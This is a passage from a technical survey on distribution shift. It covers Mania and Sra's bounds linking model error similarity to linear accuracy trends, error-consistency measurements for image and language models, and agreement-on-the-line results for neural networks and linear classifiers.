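Suppose first that ν₁ and ν₂ are zero. The groups that were empty then stay empty, and the models remain ordered after the shift. If the shift multiplies p₂₃ by a factor r₂₃ and p₃ by a factor r₃, the shifted accuracies satisfy

y₂ − y₁ = r₂₃(x₂ − x₁)

y₃ − y₂ = r₃(x₃ − x₂)

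The two factors are therefore the slopes of the segments that join the three points. If they are equal, the points lie on a straight line. If not, the vertical distance from the middle point to the line through the outer two is

residual = |r₃ − r₂₃| · (x₂ − x₁)(x₃ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₁)

Closeness keeps both factors between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, so they differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂. Replacing |r₃ − r₂₃| with δ₁ + δ₂ gives the main term of Mania and Sra's Proposition 1.

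When the νs are positive, a few examples can enter groups that were empty, such as those that only the weakest model gets right. Bounding their effect adds

max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₁)) · ν₂

which completes the proposition.

Mania and Sra measured closeness (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008) on ImageNet. With these values and accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the main term is 0.69 × 0.05 = 0.0345. The other terms add 0.008 + 1.5 × 0.008 = 0.020, so the residual is at most about 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. If the line is moved halfway towards the middle point, all three points lie within about 2.7 percentage points of it.

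A corollary covers a whole set of ordered models. Some line passes within

(25/64) · (highest − lowest accuracy) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · max(ν₁, ν₂)

of every point. For the ImageNet models, whose accuracies run from 21% to 83%, this comes to 10.8 points. The largest residual from the fitted plain line was only 4.4 points, so the trend is much tighter than the corollary guarantees.

### Why both conditions are needed

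Mania and Sra give an example of three models that are perfectly ordered both before and after the shift, but whose accuracies are far from a line. The original accuracies are again 60%, 70% and 80%. The shift raises the share of examples that only the middle and best models get right from 10% to 40%, lowers the share that all three get right from 60% to 50%, and removes the examples that only the best model gets right. The shifted accuracies are therefore 50%, 90% and 90%. A line through the points for the worst and best models would put the middle model at 70%, so its residual is 0.2.

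ImageNet-A, which consists of images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, is roughly a real case of this. If the models were ordered, selecting images this way would remove every image that separates weaker models from the ResNet-50 and make the images that separate it from better models much more common. This would produce the bend in the measured trend.

In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) interpret low dominance probability to mean that examples can be ordered from easy to hard, and write that the results of highly similar models on two test sets cluster around a line. They do not mention closeness, but these examples show that the argument also requires it.

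The opposite case combines a moderate shift with dissimilar models. Let the three models keep their accuracies but make errors independently. The share that all three get right is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6%, and the other shares follow in the same way. The shift in the next table satisfies the closeness values measured on ImageNet:

| Models that are right | Original share | Shifted share |
|---|---|---|
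| All three | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Weakest and best | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| Best only | 9.6% | 14.0% |
| Weakest only | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Middle and best | 22.4% | 15.0% |
| Weakest and middle | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Middle only | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| None | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Apart from the examples all three models get right, every group the middle model gets right shrinks and every group it gets wrong grows. The shifted accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model becomes the least accurate and has a residual of 0.163. For ordered models, the same closeness values limit the residual to 0.055.

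### The measurements on ImageNet

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had evaluated. Every dominance probability was below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. By comparison, the three values in the example with independent errors are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.18. Dominance probabilities also fell as the difference in accuracy grew, so a model rarely misclassifies an image that a much less accurate model gets right.

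The 66 models form 45,760 triples, each with six relevant groups, which gives 274,560 pairs of probabilities to check for closeness. All the pairs satisfy the condition with the values (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008), and 95% satisfy it with the much tighter values (0, 0.25, 0.005, 0.005). The probabilities are estimated from finite test sets, so sampling error accounts for some of the spread.

The proof still works if closeness fails for some triples. To show that every model is near the line through the weakest and the best, closeness is required only for triples that contain both of those models. With 66 models, there are just 64 such triples.

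### When the order is only approximate

Since real dominance probabilities are not zero, the 5.5-point bound does not strictly apply to the ImageNet models. For three models with equally spaced accuracies, a simple bound holds whether or not they are ordered. The middle model's residual is half the difference between the two steps in shifted accuracy, y₃ − y₂ and y₂ − y₁. The steps were equal before the shift, so a residual can arise only if the shift changes some groups more than others. Adding up the largest changes that closeness allows gives

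residual ≤ m(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 2(ν₁ + ν₂)

where m is the share of examples on which one of two neighbouring models is right and the other wrong, averaged over the two neighbouring pairs. For any pair, that share equals the accuracy gap plus twice the dominance probability. A dominance probability of 0.05 therefore has the same effect on the main term as doubling a 10-point gap.

The table applies this to accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The first row uses Proposition 1, which is slightly tighter for ordered models.

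| Models' errors | m | Largest residual, closeness for all groups | Largest residual, closeness for 95% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 10% | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Dominance probabilities of 0.05 | 20% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Independent | 42% | 17.1 points | 7.3 points |

Mania and Sra searched for the worst case numerically over a grid of possible probabilities. For dominance probabilities up to 0.05, they also found a largest residual of 4.5 points with the tighter closeness values, but only 8.4 points with the wider ones, because their grid was too coarse to find the maximum. The residual reaches 9.5 points if each of the four groups that break the order contains 2.5% of the examples and the shift changes every group by the full amount allowed. As before, moving the line halfway towards the middle point halves these figures.

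The two conditions also guarantee that a model with a large enough lead stays ahead after the shift, which the classical bounds could not do. The share of examples on which only the better model is right is at least 69% of its original value, minus 1 point. The share on which only the worse model is right grows by at most 38% of its original value, plus 1.6 points. If that second share is 5% on the original test set (a dominance probability of 0.05), a lead of 9 points there is enough for the better model to stay ahead.

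### Why a bent line can look like a probit curve

Suppose that the models are ordered, the νs are zero, and one middle model lies as far below the line through the weakest and best models as the bound allows. The segment from the weakest model to the middle one must then have the smallest permitted slope, 1 − δ₁, and the segment from the middle model to the best one must have the largest, 1 + δ₂. Every other model must lie on one of these segments, so the trend consists of two straight pieces. For example, a model between the weakest and the middle one splits the examples that separate those two into two parts. The shift multiplies the probability of the whole group by 1 − δ₁ and can't multiply the probability of either part by less, so it must multiply both by exactly that factor.

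On plain axes, a probit line can be hard to tell from a bent line. For example, a probit line with a slope of 1 and a displacement of 0.35, the typical figure for the new ImageNet test set, becomes a curve on plain axes. Its slope there rises from 0.71 to 1.31 as original accuracy rises from 21% to 83%, just inside the measured limits of 0.69 and 1.38. Midway, the curve lies 4.3 points below the straight line joining its ends. A two-piece line that bends at the same point stays within 1.5 points of the curve, which helps to explain why both shapes fit the ImageNet results so well.

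Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit may simply mean that the models come close to saturating the bound. How close they come depends on which closeness values are used. With the values that cover 95% of the groups, Proposition 1 allows the middle of the trend to lie up to 5.1 points below the line through its ends, which is close to the probit curve's 4.3 points. With the values that cover all groups, it allows up to 12.7 points, so the models are far from the limit.

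The bound is also symmetric, so it allows a trend that curves above the line as well as one that curves below it. The argument from similar errors does not explain why models should be near the lower limit. It is therefore consistent with the observed shape but does not predict it, whereas the difficulty model does predict the direction of the curve for a harder test set.

### CIFAR-10 and the definition of closeness

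The guarantee is poor for CIFAR-10, although the trend there is very tight. For 30 models, Mania and Sra found that all the dominance probabilities were below 0.08 and most were at most 0.04. These values are low partly because the models are so accurate. A model with 95% accuracy leaves only 5% of examples on which a worse model could be right where it is wrong. If models with accuracies of 93% and 95% made errors independently, their dominance probability would be 0.93 × 0.05, or about 0.047. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a study of language models, requires a measure of similarity to correct for this effect. The proof requires only that the dominance probability be small, whatever the reason.

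Closeness is the main difficulty. Covering all the relevant groups on CIFAR-10.1, the first rebuilt test set, requires δ₂ = 1.7 and ν₂ = 0.02. For original accuracies from 83.3% to 98.4%, these values give a bound of 11 points for a whole ordered set, while the new accuracies span only about 28 points. Mania and Sra note that only groups with at most 3% of the original examples need such a large δ₂. The values δ₂ = 0.8 and ν₂ = 0.01 are enough for all larger groups and for over 95% of all groups. If the remaining groups could be ignored, the bound would fall to about 5 points.

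The definition is part of the problem because it treats two distributions as close when the groups hardly change in size. On CIFAR-10, the plain trend has a slope of 1.69, so the examples separating ordered models become 1.69 times as common. This makes δ₂ large even if the line is exact. The proof uses only the difference between the factors r₂₃ and r₃, not their distance from 1. A definition that compared each group's growth with the slope of the trend could therefore give a better guarantee for CIFAR-10, provided that the factors are similar to one another.

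For ordered models, this also shows that the closeness condition is already near to the conclusion. Apart from the νs, it requires the slopes between pairs of models to lie within certain limits, and points joined by segments of similar slope must lie near a line. The order ensures that only the two groups separating neighbouring models matter, whereas dissimilar models can fall off the line because of changes in any of the six groups.

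Measuring closeness also requires labels for the shifted test set. Anyone who has those labels can plot the accuracies directly, so the condition can help explain a trend but can't predict one for a new shift. The measured closeness also depends on the chosen models, and adding one model can make the same two distributions look much further apart.

### Trends that survive when a condition fails

The model that Mania and Sra left out, one of three Fisher-vector models, had this effect. Including it adds 12,870 groups, of which 666 fall outside the closeness limits, and 195 of those are far from the rest. Yet the model lies close to the trend. Mania and Sra do not know why this version differs so much from the others.

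The conditions are therefore sufficient for an approximate line but not necessary. The linear classifiers of the Gaussian model are another counterexample, because they can stay on their line even when their errors are nearly independent. Mania and Sra left open whether models in practice ever follow a line when the conditions fail.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tested both conditions on models that lie above the ImageNet line. One was a large network pretrained on other images. The team stopped training it on ImageNet partway through, when its effective robustness was highest. Its dominance probabilities were higher than those among the standard models. Closeness still held for 99.8% of the groups, and the models above the line did not visibly violate it. The remaining 0.2% is about the share of violations that the omitted Fisher-vector model had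 produced by itself.

This result supports the view that models leave the line when their errors become dissimilar. The test could have come out differently, because the bounds are loose enough for a model to lie a few points above the line without breaking either condition. But a model with dissimilar errors can also stay close to the line. In the same test, a version of CLIP fitted to ImageNet had almost no effective robustness, although its dominance probabilities were still higher than those of standard models. This is a practical exception of the kind that Mania and Sra had asked about.

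A trend can also fail when models are similar but the shift gives much more weight to the few examples that a weaker model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong. CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set from Kaplun and colleagues on which better networks do worse, is an extreme case. They measured a drop in accuracy of about 20 points from the weaker network to the stronger one, so the weaker network must be right and the stronger one wrong on at least about 20% of the images. With a dominance probability of 0.05 and the closeness values from ImageNet, that share could not exceed 8.5%.

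Mania and Sra take the similarity of models' errors as given and leave open whether it comes from the training data, the kinds of model people use, or something else.

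## How similar models' errors are, and why

The classifiers people train get largely the same examples wrong. The argument from similar errors relies on this fact but does not explain it. Part of the overlap follows from accuracy alone, so a useful measure of similarity has to subtract that part.

### Agreement beyond chance

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be two models' error rates, and let their similarity be the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent,

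expected similarity = μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models with this baseline. Over all 2,145 pairs, the mean similarity was 0.85 and the mean baseline 0.62.

Two models with error rates of 20% and 30% have the same baseline, 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62. If their similarity is 0.85, they disagree on 15% of examples. Only the better model is right on 12.5% of all examples, and only the worse one is right on 2.5%. The pair's dominance probability is therefore 2.5%, whereas it would be 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, if their errors were independent.

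Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned the comparison into a single number, error consistency:

κ = (observed similarity − expected similarity)/(1 − expected similarity)

κ is 0 for independent errors, 1 for models that are wrong on exactly the same examples, and negative for models whose errors overlap less than chance predicts. For the pair above, κ is 0.23/0.38, or 0.61. Their accuracies differ by 10 points, so their similarity can't exceed 0.90 and κ can't exceed 0.74.

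The correction matters most for accurate models. On CIFAR-10, Mania and colleagues compared 20 random configurations from an automated search over network designs. Their mean similarity was 97.5%, compared with 85% on ImageNet. Their mean accuracy was 96.8%, so independent errors alone would give a similarity of 93.8%. Based on these averages, κ is about 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet.

### Architecture and the training procedure

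The errors may overlap because the models are variations on a few designs. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, on outlines, silhouettes and pictures with the texture of a different object. Average consistency between networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the kind of image. Networks from the same design family were somewhat more consistent with each other, but the most consistent pair on outlines, at 0.793, came from different families and had 18 and 121 layers.

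Meding and colleagues took a standard network trained on ImageNet and varied its architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random starting weights one at a time, and κ stayed near 0.7. Changing the architecture affected κ hardly more than small random variations in the computing hardware did. Differences in design therefore have little effect on which images these networks get wrong, although all of them learn by gradually adjusting their weights to reduce errors on the training data.

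Networks that learn this way seem to learn images in a common order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of several networks and recorded which images each copy classified correctly at each stage of training. They scored every image by the share of copies that got it right, averaged over training, so images learned early score high. On ImageNet, the scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then others.

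Networks also rarely misclassified an image once they had learned it, so a shared learning order could plausibly produce the nearly ordered sets of models that Mania and Sra assume. Weak and strong networks would have stopped at different points in the same sequence.

However, gradual training does not produce a common learning order on every dataset. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate two heavily overlapping Gaussian clouds, and the networks learned the examples in unrelated orders. The common order also disappeared when the team gave real photographs random labels. The common order therefore depends on some structure linking the images to their labels.

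### Training data

The similarity between models does not come from training on the same images. Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into parts and trained a separate group of networks on each. The groups came to classify the images in a common test set correctly in almost the same order. Meding and colleagues also found a κ of about 0.7 between networks trained on disjoint samples of ImageNet.

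These experiments rule out shared individual examples as the main cause, but not a shared source, because every part of a split dataset comes from the same collection process and has the same kinds of backgrounds, camera angles and labelling conventions.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) looks at models whose training differs more. It combined the internal features of two models and trained a linear classifier on them. Accuracy rose more when the two models had been trained on different datasets than when they differed only in their starting weights. A ResNet-50 combined best with a version of CLIP. The paper concludes that differently trained models learn overlapping sets of features, neither of which contains the other.

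That fits the finding that pretrained networks above the ImageNet line had higher dominance probabilities than standard models. But CLIP also has a different training objective, matching images with captions, so its success as a partner can't be credited to the data alone.

### Difficulty and wrong labels

The difficulty that networks share is not just a property of the image. If it were, people would fail on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with ten observers. On the pictures with conflicting textures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50. More accurate networks were closer to people on silhouettes, but not on outlines or the pictures with conflicting textures. These pictures are unusual, however, and people can usually tell which ordinary photographs networks find hard.

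Hacohen and colleagues also compared the neural networks with AdaBoost, which adds up many weak classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the order in which AdaBoost learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order, so the data alone do not determine the order either. But the networks also learned most of the images that AdaBoost learned. This overlap matters more for the linear trend than the order does, because dominance probability depends only on a model's final answers.

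Meding and colleagues attribute the high consistency to the many ImageNet images that every network gets right or every network gets wrong. When they removed those images, κ fell, often to nearly zero. They take this as evidence that the dataset hides real differences between models.

But much of that drop is unavoidable. Two networks with 69% accuracy and a κ of 0.7 disagree on about 13% of all images. Removing the images on which all the networks agree leaves 37.5% of the test set. That remainder still contains every disagreement, so the two networks disagree on 34% of it, which alone lowers κ to about 0.3. A fairer test would use one group of networks to choose the images and measure κ in another group.

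Wrong labels also create shared errors, because every model that recognises the object is marked wrong. But they can explain fewer than half of the images that all the networks tested by Meding and colleagues got wrong. Those images make up 14.3% of ImageNet's validation set, and an estimate cited by the team puts the mislabelled share of the set at only about 6%.

### Language models

Researchers have recently measured shared errors on a much larger scale in language models. In multiple-choice tests they can check whether two models that are both wrong also choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with the published answers from two leaderboards:

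| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They then used regression to see which pairs of models overlapped most. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and the models' accuracy had a far larger effect. For models from different developers, the regression predicts 74% agreement if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation below.

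*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same pattern with a measure called CAPA. CAPA has the same form as κ, but it uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and also within each of the 14 subjects that one of the benchmarks covers.

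So among language models, similarity does grow with capability, even after correcting for accuracy, but the reason is less clear. Faulty questions could contribute, because they account for a larger share of better models' errors. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, they account for 6% of the errors of a model with 50% accuracy, but 30% of the errors of one with 90%. Accurate models would also tend to agree on those questions, since they would all give the truly correct answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't allow for differences between questions or between wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason.

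The same paper includes a small test of architecture. It compares Falcon Mamba, which does not use the usual transformer design, with transformers of similar size and accuracy:

| CAPA between models with | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different architecture | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different developers, both transformers | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Different developers and architectures | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

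The paper suggests that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The results for base models support this, but among the instruction-tuned models, the two most alike are transformers from different developers. The test includes only one Mamba design, so it can't settle the question. The pattern is clearer for instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, which goes with higher similarity in every row. The paper suggests this is because developers may use similar instruction data.

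Work from 2026 confirms that choosing models from different families removes only part of the overlap in their errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims. They read each model's judgement from its internal activations and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also reports substantial correlations across families. In that study, the effect of a shared family could not be distinguished from zero after adjusting for capability and subject.

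For two models with equal error rates, the ordinary correlation between their errors equals κ, so the correlations measured for language models can be roughly compared with the 0.6 to 0.7 typical of ImageNet networks. They are lower, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but still high enough to matter in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another have an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes.

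Models that choose the same wrong option when they fail do not necessarily fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%, so on at least 7.9% of the questions the best model was wrong and some weaker model was right. Dominance probability, and therefore the argument for a line, depends on such questions, not on which wrong option the models choose.

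The causes are hard to separate here because developers seldom publish their training data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists shared pretraining biases, shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible explanations for errors that models from two companies have in common, but its 46 questions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Consequences for the linear trend

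Similar errors limit how far a shift can separate two equally accurate models. If both models have 69% accuracy and their κ is 0.7, the first is right and the second wrong on 6.4% of all examples, and the reverse is true on another 6.4%. Suppose the shift shrinks either group by at most 31% or enlarges it by at most 38%, the main limits that Mania and Sra measured on ImageNet. The models' shifted accuracies can then differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, ignoring the small absolute changes that Mania and Sra's condition also allows. The limit would be about 10 points for a κ of 0.3, and 15 points for independent errors.

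If architecture, training settings and the choice of training sample hardly affect which examples a model gets wrong, changing them should leave the model on the line. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10.

Training on data from another source should make it easier for a model to leave the line. The evidence is mixed, because a fine-tuned CLIP model stayed close to the ImageNet line even though its errors differed from those of standard models.

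People's accuracies may not fall on the networks' line if people and networks find different images hard. In Recht and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, graduate students did slightly better on the new images, while every network did worse.

Wrong labels in the test sets should change the slope without scattering the points. If a fraction e₁ of the original labels and a fraction e₂ of the new ones are wrong, and every model is marked wrong on those examples, a line on untransformed axes stays straight and its slope is multiplied by (1 − e₂)/(1 − e₁). With 6% wrong labels in the original set and 10% in the new one, the slope would fall by about 4%. None of these studies has tested this prediction.

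None of them has tested whether a common learning order produces the line, either. One could train networks on data with no common order, such as the overlapping Gaussian clouds, and then apply a shift. Miller and colleagues' theorem predicts that linear classifiers would still follow a line if the shift kept the clouds round and moved them in a random direction. If the networks in this experiment followed a line, that would show that a shared order is not necessary. A shared order could still keep the points close together on photographs, where the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

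## Why agreement between models follows the same line

Two models agree on an input if they give the same prediction, right or wrong. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can be done with unlabelled images from a new hospital or forest. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks on shifted data against their agreement on the original test set. The line was nearly the same as in the usual plot of accuracies.

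On probit axes, whenever the accuracies fit a line with an R² of at least 0.95, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. When the R² for accuracy was 0.75 or less, agreement also fit a line poorly. These thresholds are just convenient cut-offs. Across more than 20 shifts, the better the accuracies fit a line, the closer that line was to the one for agreement.

The last two columns below show the shifted accuracy calculated from each fitted line for a model with 80% original accuracy.

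| Shifted test data | Agreement slope | Agreement intercept | Agreement R² | From accuracy line | From agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 | 68.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 | 68.7% | 70.7% |
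| FMoW, later years | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 | 73.8% | 75.2% |

The two slopes differed significantly only on CIFAR-10.2. R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement on the cancer-tissue images of Camelyon17, and 0.74 for accuracy and 0.42 for agreement on the wildlife photographs.

This makes it possible to estimate shifted accuracy without labels for the shifted test set. If a line fits the agreements closely, one can use it to convert each model's original accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy. A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on eight shifts with a strong trend, and about 5 points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. In the table, the agreement line slightly overestimates shifted accuracy for all six shifts.

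### Why accuracy does not settle agreement

Agreement between models is an extra test for any theory of the trend because the models' accuracies constrain it only loosely. With two classes, two models that are each 90% accurate can agree on anything from 80% to 100% of the inputs. If a shift lowers both accuracies to 80%, the range becomes 60% to 100%. The accuracy theorems for linear classifiers determine each model's accuracy on the shifted test set, but not how often two models make the same mistakes.

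Agreement also does not depend on the labels. Replacing a tenth of the labels in the shifted test set with random ones would lower the models' accuracies but leave their agreement unchanged. Whether the two lines match therefore depends on how the labels relate to the inputs as well as on the inputs themselves.

Earlier work had found that two copies of a network, trained with different random seeds, agree on the original distribution about as often as they are right. If that equality held on both test sets, the line for agreement would have to match the line for accuracy. But Baek and colleagues found the same line for pairs of models with different architectures and for pairs saved at different stages of one training run. For most pairs, agreement did not equal average accuracy on either test set. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that this earlier work also does not explain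 how often independently trained models should agree.

The match also holds for fewer kinds of model than the accuracy trend does. When the shift is fog, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines follow the same accuracy line as the networks, but the agreement between models of each kind has a different slope. A theory that predicted matching lines for every model on the accuracy line would therefore be wrong.

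### What the difficulty model predicts

In the Gaussian difficulty model, a model is right when difficulty plus noise, τ + Z, falls below its skill. To find the agreement of two models, we also have to say how their noise is related. Suppose that it is independent. The two sums τ + Z₁ and τ + Z₂ then follow a bivariate normal distribution, and because they share τ, their correlation is

r = σ²/(σ² + 1)

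Let z₁ and z₂ be the models' probit accuracies, and let Φ₂(a, b; r) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation r fall below a and b. With two classes, models agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = Φ₂(z₁, z₂; r) + Φ₂(−z₁, −z₂; r)

A uniform increase in difficulty lowers both z₁ and z₂ by δ and leaves r unchanged. For agreement to follow the accuracy line, its probit would also have to fall by δ. The table shows whether it does for two equally accurate models with σ = 1 and δ = 0.4. The last column is for the case where there are many classes and two wrong models never choose the same class, so they agree only when both are right.

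| Original accuracy of both models | Fall in probit accuracy | Fall in probit agreement, two classes | Fall in probit agreement, many classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

With two classes, agreement need not follow the accuracy line under the model. The two trends are close for very accurate classifiers but separate as accuracy falls, because two classifiers that are both wrong must give the same answer. At 50% accuracy, these classifiers would still agree on two thirds of the inputs.

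With many classes, the model comes close to predicting the observed match. Equally skilled models are both right when τ plus the larger of Z₁ and Z₂ falls below their skill. The larger of two independent standard normal variables is itself roughly normal, with variance 0.68, so agreement behaves like the accuracy of a single model with slightly less noise. Its probit falls by about

δ · √(σ² + 1)/√(σ² + 0.68)

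which is 9% more than δ when σ = 1 and under 2% more when σ = 3. If one model is much weaker than the other, the two agree almost exactly where the weaker one is right, so their agreement lies on the accuracy line.

Real networks sometimes predict the same wrong class, which puts them between the two cases. This may be why the measured agreement lines are slightly optimistic.

### Three kinds of disagreement in regression

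Lee and colleagues analysed the question for random-feature networks, where they define disagreement as the mean squared difference between two networks' predictions. It depends on what the two networks have in common:

- Independent disagreement: different training samples and different random first layers.
- Shared-sample disagreement: the same training sample, but different first layers.
- Shared-weight disagreement: the same first layer, but different training samples.

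Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, for overparameterised networks without a ridge penalty, independent and shared-sample disagreement each follow an exact line as width varies, with the same slope as the line for risk.

The simplest case is two networks that are trained on the same sample and differ only in their random first layers. Their expected squared disagreement is twice the variance that those layers cause, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws of a random quantity is twice its variance. This variance is also the only part of the risk that depends on width. The shift multiplies it by a, so risk and disagreement follow lines with the same slope.

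The intercepts differ because risk also includes error that both networks share, such as error from having too little data. Shared error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example of a ReLU network under the even shift, all three lines have a slope of 1.14, but the intercept is 0 for shared-sample disagreement, 0.006 for independent disagreement and 0.034 for risk. Using the shared-sample line to predict risk would underestimate every network's shifted error by 0.034. For an infinitely wide network, the estimate would be 0.087 instead of 0.121.

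No single line relates the values of shared-weight disagreement before and after the shift, because it contains two terms that depend on width in different ways. There is also no exact line for underparameterised networks, and a ridge penalty makes the lines approximate, as it does for risk.

Lee and colleagues then trained random-feature networks on real images, using 1,000 training examples and 3,000 to 49,000 hidden units. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, which contain artificially corrupted images, and on images from a new hospital in Camelyon17. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on all three, although the images are not Gaussian. Risk showed no clear linear trend, especially on Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17.

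In these experiments, disagreement could follow a straight line even when risk did not. By contrast, Baek and colleagues found that the agreement of trained neural networks on Camelyon17 scattered along with their accuracy. The two studies differ in both models and measures, since the random-feature study varies only the width of its networks and uses squared error instead of the share of matching predictions. Agreement may therefore work as a warning sign only for a varied collection of models.

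### Linear classifiers with random starting weights

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter asked when, in classification, the agreement line has the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. They used the Gaussian classes of Miller and colleagues, with noise covariance σ²Σ, and a shift that only rescales the means and the noise. This shift changes every linear classifier's probit accuracy from z to mz, where m is the slope of the accuracy line.

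For any two classifiers, agreement is again

Φ₂(z₁, z₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−z₁, −z₂; ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between their scores within a class. The paper calls it the similarity score. It equals the cosine of the angle between Σ^(1/2)w₁ and Σ^(1/2)w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the classifiers' weights, and the shift doesn't change it. The table gives the result for two classifiers with 90% accuracy and m = 0.6, which lowers both to 78%.

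| Similarity score ρ | Original agreement | Shifted agreement | Predicted by accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.6% | 70.9% |
| 0.3 | 84.3% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| 0.9 | 93.8% | 89.4% | 82.2% |

Agreement matches the accuracy line only if ρ is about 0.4. More similar classifiers agree too often after the shift to fit the line, and less similar ones agree too seldom. The accuracy line itself doesn't depend on this similarity and holds for any set of linear classifiers. In a numerical search, the acceptable range of ρ narrowed and moved towards zero as the shift became larger.

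Why should trained classifiers have the right similarity? The paper approximates gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, by a mixture of its starting and end points:

w = a·w* + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here w* is the best possible classifier and ε is a random direction at right angles to it. The value of a ranges from 0, for a classifier that has learned nothing, to 1, for one that has finished learning. Real training doesn't follow such a simple path, but in simulations with 500 features, logistic classifiers trained from random starting weights had similarity scores distributed like those of the mixtures.

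When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the similarity of two mixtures is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂·ε₁ᵀε₂

The last term is small because, as in the theorem of Miller and colleagues, random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles. For each classifier, a is its probit accuracy divided by that of the best classifier, z*, so the expected similarity is z₁z₂/z*². In the paper's simulations, z* is 2, which corresponds to 97.7% accuracy. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy then have an expected similarity of 0.41, almost exactly the required value in the table. With 500 features, their actual similarity is within 0.07 of 0.41 95% of the time.

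The calculation also shows when the match fails:

- If the task is hard, even the best classifier has low accuracy. With a best accuracy of 91%, two classifiers at 90% have a similarity of 0.91 and agree far too often after the shift.
- If the shift is very large (m = 0.2), the acceptable range is so narrow that the simulated classifiers miss it.
- If most of the noise lies in a few directions, random starting weights behave as if there were few dimensions. Their similarity then varies widely and the agreements scatter.

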